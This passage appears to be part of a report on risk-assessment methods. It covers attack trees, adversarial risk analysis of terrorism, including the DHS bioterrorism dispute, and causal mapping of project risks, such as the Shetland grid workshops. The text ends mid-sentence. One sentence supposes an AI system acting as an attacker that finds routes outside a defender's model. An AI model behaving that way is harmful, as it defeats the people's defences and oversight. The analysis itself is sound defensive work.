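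None of this helps if the leaf values are guesses, but the analyst can see how much the guesses matter. Raising the cost of a leaf never lowers the cost of the cheapest attack. The analyst can therefore calculate that cost with the lowest plausible leaf costs and again with the highest, and the true value must lie between the two results. If the credential costs between 8 and 14, the flaw between 6 and 10, and the forgery between 5 and 9, the theft costs between 8 and 14.

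### Ordered steps, defenders and accidents

An ordinary AND node doesn't specify the order in which its children have to happen, although analysts often have one in mind. *Beyond 2014*, a survey of formal methods for attack trees (Wideł, Audinot and colleagues, 2019), gives an example from Schneier's original article. To read a message on a computer's hard drive, the attacker has to get access to the drive and read the file, in that order. Later authors added a sequential AND node, or SAND, whose children have to succeed from left to right.

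This matters most for time. Steps under an AND node can run at the same time, so the node takes as long as its slowest child. Times under a SAND node add up. Suppose a thief wants to copy a bank card and learn its PIN at a cash machine. Fitting a card reader takes 10 minutes and reading a card takes another 60. Fitting a camera takes 5 minutes and filming someone typing a PIN takes another 60. If the thief can do both jobs at once, the attack takes max(10 + 60, 5 + 60) = 70 minutes. Adding up all the steps would give 135 minutes, and taking the maximum everywhere would give 60, which is too short to fit the reader and read a card.

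Without shared leaves, the calculation with SAND nodes is as quick as before. Shared leaves make it much harder, because branches can require contradictory orders. For instance, one branch may require the attacker to copy a key before entering a building, while another requires the reverse order. An ordinary decision diagram doesn't record order. In 2022, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues knew of general methods for trees with both ordering and shared leaves, but considered them too slow and left finding an efficient one as an open problem.

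The trees so far contain only the attacker's actions. *How hard can it be?* (2024) explains that the defender in such a model can analyse and improve the system before anyone uses it, but does nothing during an attack. Attack-defence trees add nodes for the defender, each of which can cancel an attack node. The attacker can then try to cancel the defence. In an example by Wideł and colleagues, an attacker needs actions a and b, plus one of c, d and e. The defender can counter d with f, and the attacker can defeat f with either g or h. So if the defender uses f, an attacker relying on a, b and d also needs g or h.

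Attack-fault-defence trees show component failures in the same diagram as attacks and defences. *Querying Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (Soltani, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2025) uses them to study Gridshield, a system that protects the electricity grid from overload when many electric cars charge at once. A sender monitors critical parts of the grid and broadcasts messages, and receivers in the chargers reduce the power. Gridshield backs up an existing load-management system, which may fail because of a cyberattack, a faulty sensor or a cloud service outage.

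An ordinary attack tree would miss scenarios in which a sensor breaks by accident and an attacker exploits the failure. The combined tree includes them, with the defences as separate nodes that the analyst can switch on or off. It also has a threshold, because the grid is at risk only if enough receivers fail. The paper presents a query language that an engineer can use to check, for example, whether Gridshield is always enough to prevent a physical overload. The engineer can also find every minimal combination of attacks and failures that includes tampering with a sensor and brings the grid down while Gridshield is off.

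Soltani and colleagues conclude that a large-scale attack is unlikely without an insider. Their model assigns no probabilities, so they can't have calculated that likelihood. The conclusion presumably rests on what an attacker would need according to the tree and on the judgement of the experts they consulted. The tree is more useful for showing which combinations of steps are sufficient for an attack, and it supports their advice to keep the existing load management alongside Gridshield.

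### What does a node stand for?

All these methods rely on a shared understanding of what the nodes mean. Mauw and Oostdijk's definition lists the actions in each attack but doesn't specify when those actions achieve the goal at the root. *On the Meaning and Purpose of Attack Trees* (Mantel and Probst, 2019) identifies three choices an analyst has to make, using the theft of money from a cash machine as its running example. The analyst has to decide whether an attack still counts if other people act between the thief's steps (purity), whether the thief has to keep the money or only hold it for a moment (persistence), and how certain it has to be that the attack caused the thief to get the money (causality). Two analysts who choose differently may disagree about which attacks belong in the tree, and therefore about the tree's value.

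Oliveira and colleagues find that nodes in published attack trees stand for goals, events, situations and objects, sometimes within one tree. In a tree about an industrial control system, one minimal attack consists only of the leaf "Database", which sits under "Incorrect estimates to customers", which in turn sits under "SCADA Compromised" (SCADA is a type of control system). A program can process this, but a reader can't tell what the attacker is supposed to do to the database.

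Even a small attack tree can be ambiguous. Oliveira and colleagues examine a tree for obtaining a PIN, in which the attacker either steals a notebook or carries out a cryptographic attack. The cryptographic attack is an AND node with the leaves "intercept transactions" and "use (weak) plain RSA". They find six possible readings of this node. For instance, the leaves could be parts of the attack or its causes.

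The tree comes from Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues, who describe its second leaf as an action by the attacker, abusing weak encryption. Oliveira and colleagues treat it as a condition on the victim's system, that weak encryption is in use. The difference affects the numbers. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues give the interception a probability of 0.95 and the weak encryption 0.01, and multiply them to get 0.0095. If 0.01 is the attacker's chance of breaking the encryption on one attempt, it may be worth trying again. If it is the chance that this victim uses weak encryption, trying again on the same victim won't help.

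Oliveira and colleagues also object that the notation has no way to represent the asset at risk, the vulnerability that makes an attack possible or the people who would suffer the loss. A tree can't show whether it describes one attacker or several who share a goal. They suspect that two people would draw completely different trees for the same scenario, but they don't test this.

They propose that analysts first describe a risk using an ontology, and then derive the attack tree from that description. An ontology is a precise list of the kinds of thing in a field and the relations between them. They use the Common Ontology of Value and Risk, which distinguishes, among other things, the attacker, the attacker's capabilities, the vulnerability, the threatening event and the loss. Analysts would describe a scenario in a graphical language based on these concepts and store the description in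 a database. A query would then pick out the threatening events and build an ordinary attack tree from them, so the existing algorithms could run on it unchanged. Each node would link to the full description, where a reader could look up who does what, and to what.

They don't object to new kinds of node as such, but they think each addition makes the notation more ambiguous unless somebody first settles what the existing nodes mean. They think SAND nodes and defence nodes have made it more ambiguous in this way.

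The critique is more convincing about the notation than about careful use of it. Schneier's method describes the attacker separately, and nearly all the leaves in his tree for opening a safe are plainly things a thief does. A team could avoid much of the confusion by writing every leaf as an action with a named actor and listing facts about the system separately as assumptions. The ontology would also let software check the descriptions and let the same data feed a fault tree or a Bayesian network. But analysts would have to record much more about each scenario, and Oliveira and colleagues present a design without testing whether it produces better trees.

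## What changes when the cause of harm is an opponent who chooses?

An engineer can estimate how often a pump fails by counting its past breakdowns. The estimate remains useful after the plant buys a second power supply, because the pump doesn't respond to the purchase. A burglar, however, may well respond to a new lock on the front door by trying the window. The chance that an attacker picks a particular route depends on the defence, so changing the defence can make last year's figures useless.

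### Two routes to the same goal

Suppose attackers can reach their goal by two routes, which succeed with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4. In the past, 80 per cent of them took the first route and 20 per cent the second. The defender now hardens the first route, which cuts its chance of success to 0.1. If attackers keep to the same proportions, their overall chance of success changes as follows:

before: 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.48

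after: 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.16

Attackers who always take the better route succeed with probability 0.5 before hardening. Afterwards they switch to the second route and succeed with probability 0.4, so hardening prevents only a fifth of their successful attacks, rather than the two-thirds it seems to prevent.

Real attackers may fall somewhere in between. If a share s of those on the first route move to the second, the chance of success after hardening is 0.16 + 0.24s, or 0.28 if half of them move. The defender can't estimate s from past attacks, because those attackers chose their routes before the first one was hardened.

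The attack-tree rules in the previous section already allow for the attacker's choice. Taking the maximum at an OR node gives 0.5 before hardening and 0.4 after. The error arises when an analyst gives each leaf a fixed probability that somebody will try it, as if the leaf were a component in a fault tree.

Past attacks can even mislead the defender about which attack is easier. Gerald Brown, an operations researcher, and Louis Anthony Cox, a risk analyst, give an example with invented figures. In Brown and Cox (2011), *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, the defender knows only the bottom row of this table:

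| Attackers | Successes with attack A | Successes with attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Attack B is easier for both groups, but A looks four times as likely to succeed overall, only because elite attackers mostly chose it. The defender therefore protects against A. If the new defences push attackers towards B, each group will succeed about twice as often as before. Recording the attackers' skill would have prevented this mistake, but defenders often don't know who attacked them or how well trained they were.

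### The dispute over bioterrorism

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed a risk assessment of 28 biological agents that terrorists might release. A presidential directive had called for such assessments to guide spending on biodefence. DHS used probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers had developed for nuclear reactors. Its event tree ran from a group's decision to attack, through the choice of target and agent, to the consequences. Experts estimated the probabilities, including those of the terrorists' decisions.

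DHS asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review the method. The council's committee reported in 2008 that the probability of an adversary's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". Experts could still supply data on threats, resources and technology, but analysts should then use a model of the terrorists' decisions to predict what they would do. The committee also found mathematical errors in the way DHS handled repeated attacks, and argued that a first attack would change every assumption in the model, so the analysis would no longer apply to a second.

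*Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), by five committee members, uses the attacks of 11 September 2001 as an illustration. It argues that experts would have given small probabilities to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center and choosing planes as weapons, and that multiplying these by the number of deaths would have made the risk look insignificant. This objection is not convincing by itself, because an analyst who adds up the expected deaths from a long list of scenarios can get a large total even if each scenario has a tiny probability. But fixed probabilities would not have shown how al-Qaeda's plans might have changed if the United States had protected planes better.

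The committee advised DHS not to base decisions on the assessment until it had corrected the problems. It recommended a simpler event tree, published probabilities and consequences instead of relative scores, and trials of three other kinds of model:

- a decision tree in which terrorists choose whatever they expect to do the most damage, while random events and US actions remain uncertain to them
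- an optimisation model in which the defender invests, the attacker responds and the defender then limits the damage
- a game-theoretic model that also allows the consequences to vary at random

DHS (2008) rejected much of this in a technical review of the committee's draft. It said that intelligence analysts had discussed the terrorists' objectives and how they made decisions before giving their probabilities, so those probabilities already reflected the adversary's intelligence. DHS added that a simpler parallel analysis had confirmed 75 to 80 per cent of its priorities. It was willing to explore other models but saw no reason to discard the existing one, especially as experts disagreed about the right approach. After the final report came out, DHS promised to adopt "all credible, substantiated and actionable recommendations" in later assessments.

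An expert who estimates that attackers will split 80 to 20 between two routes may have thought carefully about what the attackers want and know. The estimate may describe today's risk well, but it holds only for today's defences, so the expert would need to give a new one for every change the defender is considering. Ten countermeasures that can be used in any combination would require 1,024 sets of estimates. A model of the attacker's decision produces all of them from one set of inputs.

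### Can a formula allow for the attacker's decision?

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defended the use of such methods. Steven Bennett had managed the assessment at DHS, and Barry Ezell and another co-author, Detlof von Winterfeldt, had polled experts for its reply to the committee. They recommended expected losses as a first indicator of terrorism risk, using a formula that Brown and Cox quote:

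risk = probability of attack × probability of success if the attack occurs × consequence of success

They argued that every probability, whether it concerns a terrorist or a machine, depends on what the person estimating it knows. This is a reasonable view. A defender can be 80 per cent sure that an attacker will choose the first route without believing that the attacker chooses at random.

The three numbers are hard to get and hard to use in choosing a defence. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, had already objected that this type of formula leaves out correlations between its terms and doesn't show a defender how best to divide a budget. He recommended models in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence and chooses accordingly.

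The second term, the probability of success "if the attack occurs", depends on how patient the attacker is. Suppose a guard is away on half of all days, and an attack succeeds with probability 0.9 when the guard is away and 0.1 otherwise. An attacker who picks a day at random succeeds half the time, but one who waits for the guard to leave succeeds 90 per cent of the time. Brown and Cox make this argument in general form. The formula can give the right answer if the analyst knows the attacker's rule for when to strike, but it has no term for that rule.

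Publishing the estimates can also change what attackers do. Brown and Cox imagine experts who rank five attacks from most to least likely. If the attacker sees the list and avoids the top two because the defender will be ready for them, and the bottom two because they seem hard, the third attack becomes certain. If the attacker instead adopts the experts' view of which attack is most likely to succeed, the attack they rank first is the one that happens, so a random ranking would have been just as accurate.

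DHS could avoid this problem by keeping its rankings secret, but the attacker may still know things the experts don't. Ezell and Andrew Collins, another co-author of the 2010 paper, replied in a letter that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't show whether the alternative methods would work on problems of realistic size. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that analysts can't take account of knowledge they lack, and that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. The second point is logically correct, but a counterexample doesn't show how often the formula misleads anyone in practice.

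They also cited research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock to argue that experts predict the actions of nations, combatants and political leaders slightly worse than chance. If experts are that poor at it, a model of the attacker's decision has the same weakness, because someone has to specify what the attacker wants.

### Hedging against what the attacker may learn

Brown and Cox recommend choosing a defence that works well whatever the attacker knows. In their main example, an attacker can carry out plan A, which has a 30 per cent chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60 per cent chance. Without protection, a successful attack kills a million people. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, which reduces the deaths if that plan succeeds to 100,000, or lightly against both, which reduces the deaths if either plan succeeds to 200,000.

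If the attacker has to choose without learning any more, an ordinary analysis correctly predicts plan B, and the defender should protect heavily against it. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, there is a 40 per cent chance that it won't and that the attacker will switch to A, which the defender has left unprotected. Light protection then saves an expected 576,000 lives, compared with 540,000 for heavy protection against B.

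The same figures give the expected deaths for each defence:

| What the attacker can find out in advance | Protect heavily against A | Protect heavily against B | Protect lightly against both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 600,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 612,000 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan will work | 450,000 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

The last row assumes that the two plans succeed or fail independently and that the attacker chooses A if both will work. Across the three rows, the probability of an attack by plan A is 0, 0.4 and 0.3. The defender can't pick the right figure without knowing what research the attacker can do.

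Robust optimisation means choosing the defence whose worst result is least bad. Here that is light protection against both plans, with at most 144,000 expected deaths. If the attacker can't find out anything, this defence leads to 60,000 more expected deaths than the best alternative.

In the last row, informing the attacker raises the chance of a successful attack from 0.60 to 0.72, which leaves the defender worse off. An uninformed attacker always attacks and succeeds 60 per cent of the time. An informed attacker does not attack after learning that neither plan will work, so the chance of an attack falls to 0.72, but every attack succeeds. Brown and Cox suggest that well-informed attackers may pose less of a threat because they sometimes choose not to attack, but here the higher success rate outweighs the fall in attacks.

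For power grids, pipelines and similar systems, they recommend putting less effort into guessing where terrorists will strike and more into resilience. An engineer can calculate whether losing a substation would cause a blackout, and where a spare line would prevent one, without knowing how likely an attack is.

### Reading an attack-defence tree as a game

An analyst can also use an attack-defence tree to work out what the attacker would choose, by treating the tree as a game. The defender picks a set of countermeasures, the attacker sees them and picks the best attack still available, and the analyst looks for the set that gives the attacker the lowest chance of success. Cox recommended this kind of model.

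In the two-route example, let the defender have enough money to harden one route, and let hardening cut either route's chance of success to 0.1. The attacker's chances are then:

| | Attacker takes the first route | Attacker takes the second route |
|---|---|---|
| Defender hardens the first route | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Defender hardens the second route | 0.5 | 0.1 |

If the defender hardens the first route, the attacker takes the second and succeeds with probability 0.4. If the defender hardens the second, the attacker takes the first and succeeds with probability 0.5. The defender should therefore harden the first route, and can decide this without estimating how many attackers will take it.

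The committee's optimisation model adds a third step, described in the National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a chapter of its report. After the attack, the defender reduces the damage with whatever is in stock. A vaccine helps only if the government bought it beforehand. Writing d for the defence, a for the attack and m for the response, the model solves:

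minimum over d of the maximum over a of the minimum over m of [damage(d, a) − mitigation(d, a, m)]

An attack-defence tree whose root is the attacker's success usually stops before this last step.

The answer depends heavily on what the attacker can see. If the defender hardens one route in secret, the best plan is to choose it at random, with probability 4/7 for the first route and 3/7 for the second. The attacker then succeeds with probability 0.27 on either route, instead of 0.4. Randomizing works only if the choice stays secret, and the committee assumed that large investments in biodefence would be visible.

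The attacker in these models also knows how well each attack would work. DHS considered this unrealistic for bioterrorism, because even the US government can't always predict an attack's consequences with its sophisticated models. It argued that the model should use the consequences terrorists expect, which would require data about them that nobody has. An attacker who hasn't noticed that the first route is harder may keep using it and succeed only 10 per cent of the time.

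Even so, the worst-case figure is useful as an upper limit. Once the defender has hardened the first route, an attacker has at most a 0.4 chance of success by either route, no matter how much they know.

A model also needs an assumption about the attacker's aims. The committee's models assume the attacker wants to maximise the damage the defender wants to minimise, and the committee cited a captured al-Qaeda training manual in support. It acknowledged that other groups may have different priorities, but pointed out that this can only make the result better for the defender than the model predicts. DHS replied that terrorists' objectives are complex and hard to express as a single quantity.

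The committee is right about the upper limit, but the best defence in the worst case may be poor against the actual attacker. Suppose a group always takes the second route because it leads to a target the group hates. Hardening the first route leaves the group's chance of success at 0.4, while hardening the second cuts it to 0.1. In the game, somebody also always attacks, so to model deterrence the analyst has to add "do nothing" to the attacker's options and estimate how much the attacker values success and fears failure.

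The upper limit, like the cost of opening Schneier's safe, covers only the routes in the tree. An attacker, whether a person or an AI system, may exceed it by finding another route. The committee suggested red teaming, in which people play the terrorists and try to win, as a relatively cheap way to learn what the defenders have overlooked. It cautioned that such exercises reveal vulnerabilities but don't directly show how to divide money among defences.

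## How is a causal map built and read?

People who draw a causal map start with whatever worries them and find out which events matter most only after drawing the arrows. Ackermann, Howick and colleagues (2014) describe a procedure for this in *Systemic risk elicitation*. They used it on a project to connect more renewable energy to the electricity grid of Shetland, a group of islands north of mainland Scotland.

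### Mapping the risks of a local grid

Shetland had no connection to the mainland grid, and its main power station was nearing the end of its life. The local network operator, Scottish Hydro Electric Power Distribution (SHEPD), wanted to use more renewable energy there without endangering the supply. Its trial, Northern Isles New Energy Solutions (NINES), began in 2011 with a budget of about £15 million, according to the research body UKERC. The University of Strathclyde's project page lists new storage heaters for 1,000 homes, which would help balance the network, so the trial depended on tenants as well as engineers.

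The researchers held one workshop with the project team, one with islanders such as councillors and wind-farm owners, and two with SHEPD's staff, 13 months apart. Each had 8 to 16 participants. *Managing projects in an uncertain and volatile world* (Ackermann, Howick and colleagues, 2012) explains how the first three worked.

The group began by collecting events. In *Learning from Mixed OR Method Practice*, Howick, Ackermann and colleagues give a typical opening question, which asked about the risks and opportunities for an energy system that would meet Shetland's needs. Participants sat in pairs and typed their answers into a laptop. The answers appeared on a shared screen without names, so people could build on each other's ideas and felt less pressure to conform. In their summary of the case in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) report that the answers included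 missed deadlines, higher energy prices and tenants not signing up.

The facilitator then clustered similar events on the screen, under headings such as suppliers, tenants and project management. This kept the growing set of statements readable and helped participants notice what was missing.

Participants then drew arrows between events. An arrow from one event to another means that the first may lead to the second. Participants had to explain their arrows, and in doing so they often identified new events. For example, someone who links "tenants do not sign up" to "higher project costs" might explain that SHEPD would have to spend more on recruitment, which belongs on the map between the two.

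Finally, the facilitator picked out the central events, which had many arrows both in and out, and the participants rated each from 0 to 100 for its effect on the project. They also judged which were most likely in the next six months and which by 2013, when SHEPD was due to settle its plans. After the workshops, the researchers analysed the maps in more detail and searched them for feedback loops.

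Cost overruns were a major concern. Missed deadlines, higher energy prices and tenants staying away, which came from different parts of the project, could all raise its costs. A manager who saw only "cost overrun" in a list of risks might just tighten spending, but one who used the map could see that talking to tenants might also help. Ackermann and colleagues describe a similar pattern in earlier projects, where overruns often began with suppliers, customers or contractors while risk managers concentrated on technical and financial risks.

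An arrow that means "may lead to" shows that one event could cause another, not that it will. SSEPD (2014), the group SHEPD belongs to, reported that customers were willing to take part and that the sign-up rate was high. Two years later, SHEPD (2016) asked the regulator to approve a smaller wind farm and an end to recruiting customers on the open market. Neither development shows that the arrow from tenants to costs was wrong.

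### Signs and loops

Many causal maps also have a sign on each arrow. A plus means that an increase in the first factor makes the second higher than it would otherwise have been, and a minus means that it makes the second lower. Signs only work for factors that can rise or fall, so "tenants do not sign up" would have to be reworded as "number of tenants signed up".

A factory under pressure to deliver its orders might have this map:

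| From | To | Sign | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Maintenance | − | Managers postpone maintenance to keep machines running |
| Production pressure | Running hours | + | Managers add shifts |
| Running hours | Backlog of orders | − | The factory makes more |
| Running hours | Breakdowns | + | Machines wear faster |
| Maintenance | Breakdowns | − | Mechanics replace worn parts in time |
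| Breakdowns | Backlog of orders | + | Stopped machines make nothing |
| Backlog of orders | Production pressure | + | Customers complain |
| Breakdowns | Concern about reliability | + | Managers notice the failures |
| Concern about reliability | Maintenance | + | Managers give the mechanics more time |

Rising production pressure reduces maintenance, so breakdowns increase, the backlog grows and production pressure rises further. This loop is reinforcing, and two of its four arrows are negative. When breakdowns increase for some other reason, managers become more concerned, so maintenance increases and breakdowns fall. This loop is balancing, and one of its three arrows is negative.

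The general rule is that a loop with an even number of negative arrows is reinforcing and a loop with an odd number is balancing. Each negative arrow reverses the direction of the change, and two reversals cancel out. The same result comes from treating the signs as +1 and −1 and multiplying them around the loop:

pressure, maintenance, breakdowns, backlog: (−1) × (−1) × (+1) × (+1) = +1, reinforcing

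breakdowns, concern, maintenance: (+1) × (+1) × (−1) = −1, balancing

A loop is reinforcing if it has an even number of negative arrows, including zero. For example, longer running hours cause breakdowns, which add to the backlog and the pressure, and these lead to even longer hours. This loop has no negative arrows, so it is reinforcing.

A reinforcing loop can be beneficial as well as harmful. If the factory turns down a few orders, the pressure falls, the mechanics catch up, breakdowns become rarer and the backlog shrinks further. A loop's sign doesn't show how fast it acts or which of two opposing loops has the stronger effect. Working those out requires weights and a simulation.

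The type of a loop doesn't depend on whether people name a factor positively or negatively. If someone replaces "maintenance" with "neglected maintenance", every arrow into or out of it changes sign. A loop through the factor has one arrow into it and one out of it, so two of the loop's signs change, which doesn't affect whether its number of negative arrows is even or odd.

### Which factors are central?

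The simplest measure of a factor's importance is the number of arrows that touch it. Outgoing arrows show how many things it affects directly, and incoming arrows show how many things directly affect it. An analyst can also count the loops each factor belongs to. The factory's map has the three loops above and a fourth, balancing loop, in which production pressure leads to longer hours, which reduce the backlog and therefore the pressure. This effect is the reason for adding shifts.

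| Factor | Arrows in | Arrows out | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakdowns | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Production pressure | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Backlog of orders | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Maintenance | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Running hours | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Concern about reliability | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Breakdowns have the most arrows, but production pressure and the backlog belong to just as many loops. Readers can also use the loops to find places to intervene. If the owners set aside mechanics' hours that managers can't cut, they remove the arrow from production pressure to maintenance. That breaks one reinforcing loop but keeps the balancing loop in which concern leads to more maintenance.

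On a map with hundreds of events, a count of direct arrows can understate the importance of an event that connects two busy areas. Ackermann and colleagues therefore measured each event's influence both locally and across the whole map. One way to measure influence across the map is to give an event one point for every direct neighbour, half a point for every event two steps away, a third for every event three steps away, and so on. An event whose only two neighbours each have nine other neighbours would score 2 + 18/2 = 11. An event with six neighbours that lead nowhere else would score 6, although it has three times as many arrows.

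A factor with many arrows is not necessarily a strong cause. Counting arrows treats them all as equal, but a single design flaw in the factory's machines might cause most of its breakdowns and have only one arrow. A factor may also rank highly because many arrows point to it. If many events lead to cost overruns, then cost overruns are an important consequence, and a manager has to look among their causes for something to change.

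The count also depends on what people talked about. A participant might divide "maintenance" into inspections, lubrication and part replacement, each with its own arrow to breakdowns. Breakdowns would then have two more incoming arrows, although nothing in the factory had changed. Someone might also draw an arrow directly from production pressure to breakdowns as shorthand for the route through maintenance, and the analyst would count the same influence twice.

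This matters for the Shetland procedure because participants rated only the events that the facilitator had picked for their connections. A severe risk with a single arrow might never have been rated. To avoid this, a facilitator could add to the list any event that a participant considers disastrous, however few arrows it has.

Even the overall number of arrows partly reflects how participants' time was divided in the workshop. The project team's map had 145 statements and 150 arrows, the islanders' 207 and 290, and the map from SHEPD's first staff workshop 156 and 197. Connecting 145 statements into one map takes at least 144 arrows, so if the team's map was in one piece, only six arrows were left to create a second route between statements or close a loop. On the same assumption, the islanders' map had 84 to spare and the staff's 42. Ackermann and colleagues explain that the project team's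 workshop was the pilot and that the team spent more of it on themes and less on arrows, so we can't conclude from the difference that the team saw a simpler project.

### Choices that shape the map

The people who attend determine much of what goes on the map. In Shetland, the regulator and a key supplier did not take part, and some invited participants had other appointments. The events about suppliers therefore came, at least in part, from people who were not suppliers. Participants could add to the map afterwards, but few did, so it mostly contains what they thought of in four or five hours. One participant wanted more time to collect risks, which would have left less time to connect them with arrows.

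Taking part in building a map also affects who can use it. Wildemeersch, Rovenskaya and Ilmola argue that stakeholders readily accept maps they have designed together. This helps a project manager who needs cooperation, but a group can agree on a wrong map. People who weren't at the Shetland workshops found the maps overwhelming and preferred lists, so the researchers reported both maps and lists of themes.

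The mapmaker also chooses where to draw the boundary. Suppose the factory's maintenance department maps only maintenance, breakdowns, running hours and concern about reliability, and leaves orders and production pressure to the sales department. All the reinforcing loops run through the omitted part, so only the balancing loop is left, and the mechanics might conclude that the factory corrects its own problems.

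*Elicitation, analysis and mitigation of systemic pandemic risks* (Gonzalez, 2021) describes a real case of this kind, in which Covid-19 disrupted health care and other infrastructure, and the damage to infrastructure then further disrupted health care. A map of hospitals alone would have missed that loop. The right boundary depends on the question. A map of one island project can reasonably treat energy prices as given, but CECAN (2020) mapped British energy policy as a whole, including how emissions, consumer prices and security of supply affect each other, so it had to include what drives prices. *Causal inference to scope environmental impact assessment of renewable energy projects* (Gazar, Borsuk and Calder, 2024) points out that established methods such as cost-benefit analysis also rest on subjective judgements about boundaries.

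It helps to word each event so that an outsider could tell whether it had happened. "Energy prices" is too vague for a signed arrow, and even "increase in energy prices" can have opposing effects. It could raise the cost of the Shetland project, but rising fuel prices were also one of the reasons for wanting more renewable energy there. A group that asks only about risks may draw the first arrow and forget the second.

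If several people or groups have made maps, someone has to decide whether to merge them. Pyrko and Dörfler describe a version of Eden and Ackermann's method in which the researcher maps each interview and then carefully merges the maps. It is hard to decide when two people mean the same thing. Suppose a production manager says that pressure causes breakdowns, and a mechanic says that breakdowns cause pressure. Merging their maps creates a reinforcing loop that neither drew. The loop may be a discovery, since each person sees only half of the process. But if the manager means pressure from customers and the mechanic means pressure to finish repairs quickly, the loop exists only because they used the same word for different things.

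Merging can also hide a disagreement. One engineer may think that inspections prevent breakdowns, while another thinks that taking apart a sound machine causes them. Both may be right about different inspections, and splitting the factor in two would preserve what each knows. The Shetland researchers avoided these problems by keeping the maps separate, as the client preferred, because it mattered which group had said what. They gave more weight to themes that appeared in all three maps.

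### Diagrams that look similar

A fishbone diagram also shows causes and effects, but it works backwards from a single event. The event is the fish's head, and the bones are categories of causes, such as equipment, people and methods. In one of Koessler and Schuett's examples, the head is the failure of an aircraft tyre. One cause is mismatched tyres, which resulted from someone replacing an old tyre with a newer version. The categories help people look beyond the obvious causes, but the diagram can't show feedback. A factory's diagram could list production pressure as a cause of breakdowns, but not show that breakdowns increase the pressure.

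Causal loop diagrams are much closer to causal maps, and some writers use the names interchangeably. They come from system dynamics, the study of how feedback makes a system change over time. Their factors are quantities that can rise and fall, every arrow has a sign, and the modeller often marks delays. The factory's map fits this definition. The Shetland maps don't, because they include events and their arrows mean "may lead to". A group can start with events and refine them later. Howick, Ackermann and Andersen (2004), in *Stirling Revisited*, propose guidelines for turning such maps into a formal simulation.

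The causal graphs of the computer scientist Judea Pearl are stricter. An arrow from maintenance to breakdowns means that changing the maintenance, with the other factors held fixed, can change the breakdowns. A missing arrow from one factor to another means that the first has no direct effect on the second. The graph must also include any factor that influences two others, or at least mark its existence if it is unmeasured.

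With a causal map, an analyst can sometimes calculate the effect of an action from ordinary records. Suppose a factory has 50 old machines and 50 new ones, and gives extra maintenance to 40 of the old and 10 of the new. With extra maintenance, 30 per cent of the old machines and 10 per cent of the new break down in a year. Without it, the figures are 50 and 20 per cent. In total, 13 of the 50 machines with extra maintenance break down, and so do 13 of the 50 without it, so the extra maintenance looks useless.

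If age influences both maintenance and breakdowns, and nothing else does, Pearl's method is to compare machines of the same age and then average over the ages:

extra maintenance for every machine: 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.20

no extra maintenance for any machine: 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.35

Extra maintenance would therefore cut the breakdown rate from 35 to 20 per cent. This calculation assumes that nothing else influences both maintenance and breakdowns. If the factory also gives extra maintenance to machines with careless operators, the figures are wrong.

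Nobody can do this with a workshop map as it stands, because a missing arrow may mean that the participants considered a connection and rejected it, or that nobody mentioned it before the session ended. The map can still suggest which factors to measure and which explanations to compare. Gazar and colleagues begin to make such comparisons by using causal inference to test competing mental models of how to reduce carbon emissions.

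Pearl's standard graphs are also acyclic, so they can't contain the factory's loops as drawn. An analyst can remove the loops by giving each factor a separate node for every month. Production pressure in January then reduces maintenance in February, which increases breakdowns in March, and no path leads back to January. The analyst must then decide how long each effect takes, which the people who drew the original map may never have discussed.

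## How can a causal map represent non-linear effects and yield numbers?

The factory's map shows how production pressure can lead to breakdowns, but not how many breakdowns to expect. Some variants of causal mapping produce numbers, though Koessler and Schuett note that people don't typically use the technique this way. To get numbers, an analyst has to add information that the people who drew the map may never have given.

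People call causal maps non-linear either because causes branch and loop instead of forming a single chain, or because an effect can be out of proportion to its cause. If the factory postpones ten repairs, it may lose an hour of production, but if it postpones twenty, it may stop for a week. A plain map shows the branches and loops, but it doesn't show proportions, because an arrow with a plus looks the same whether doubling the cause doubles the effect or multiplies it by ten.

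### When two paths disagree

Signs alone often can't settle whether a change helps or harms. Suppose the factory increases its running hours by 1 per cent. The machines make more, which directly raises output by 0.3 per cent. But breakdowns also rise by 0.8 per cent, and each 1 per cent rise in breakdowns cuts output by 0.5 per cent. To get the net effect, the analyst multiplies the weights along each path and adds up the paths:

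direct path: +0.3

path through breakdowns: 0.8 × (−0.5) = −0.4

net effect: 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1

Running the machines 10 per cent longer would therefore reduce output by 1 per cent. If breakdowns were a little less disruptive, with a weight of −0.3 instead of −0.5, the net effect would be 0.3 − 0.24 = +0.06, and longer hours would increase output even though the signs on the map are the same.

This arithmetic needs a weight for every arrow, in units that match from one arrow to the next. It also assumes that each effect is proportional to its cause and that no path leads back to its start.

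### How much does a loop amplify a change?

A loop returns part of a change to the factor where the change began. That share, g, is the product of the weights around the loop. If the arrows in the factory's loop from pressure through maintenance, breakdowns and backlog have weights of −0.8, −0.9, +0.7 and +1, g is about 0.5. An initial increase of 1 in production pressure then leads to a further increase of 0.5, then 0.25, and so on, so the total, 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + …, approaches 2.

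A textbook chapter from LibreTexts derives the general formula in the context of climate. The total change is the push plus whatever the loop returns:

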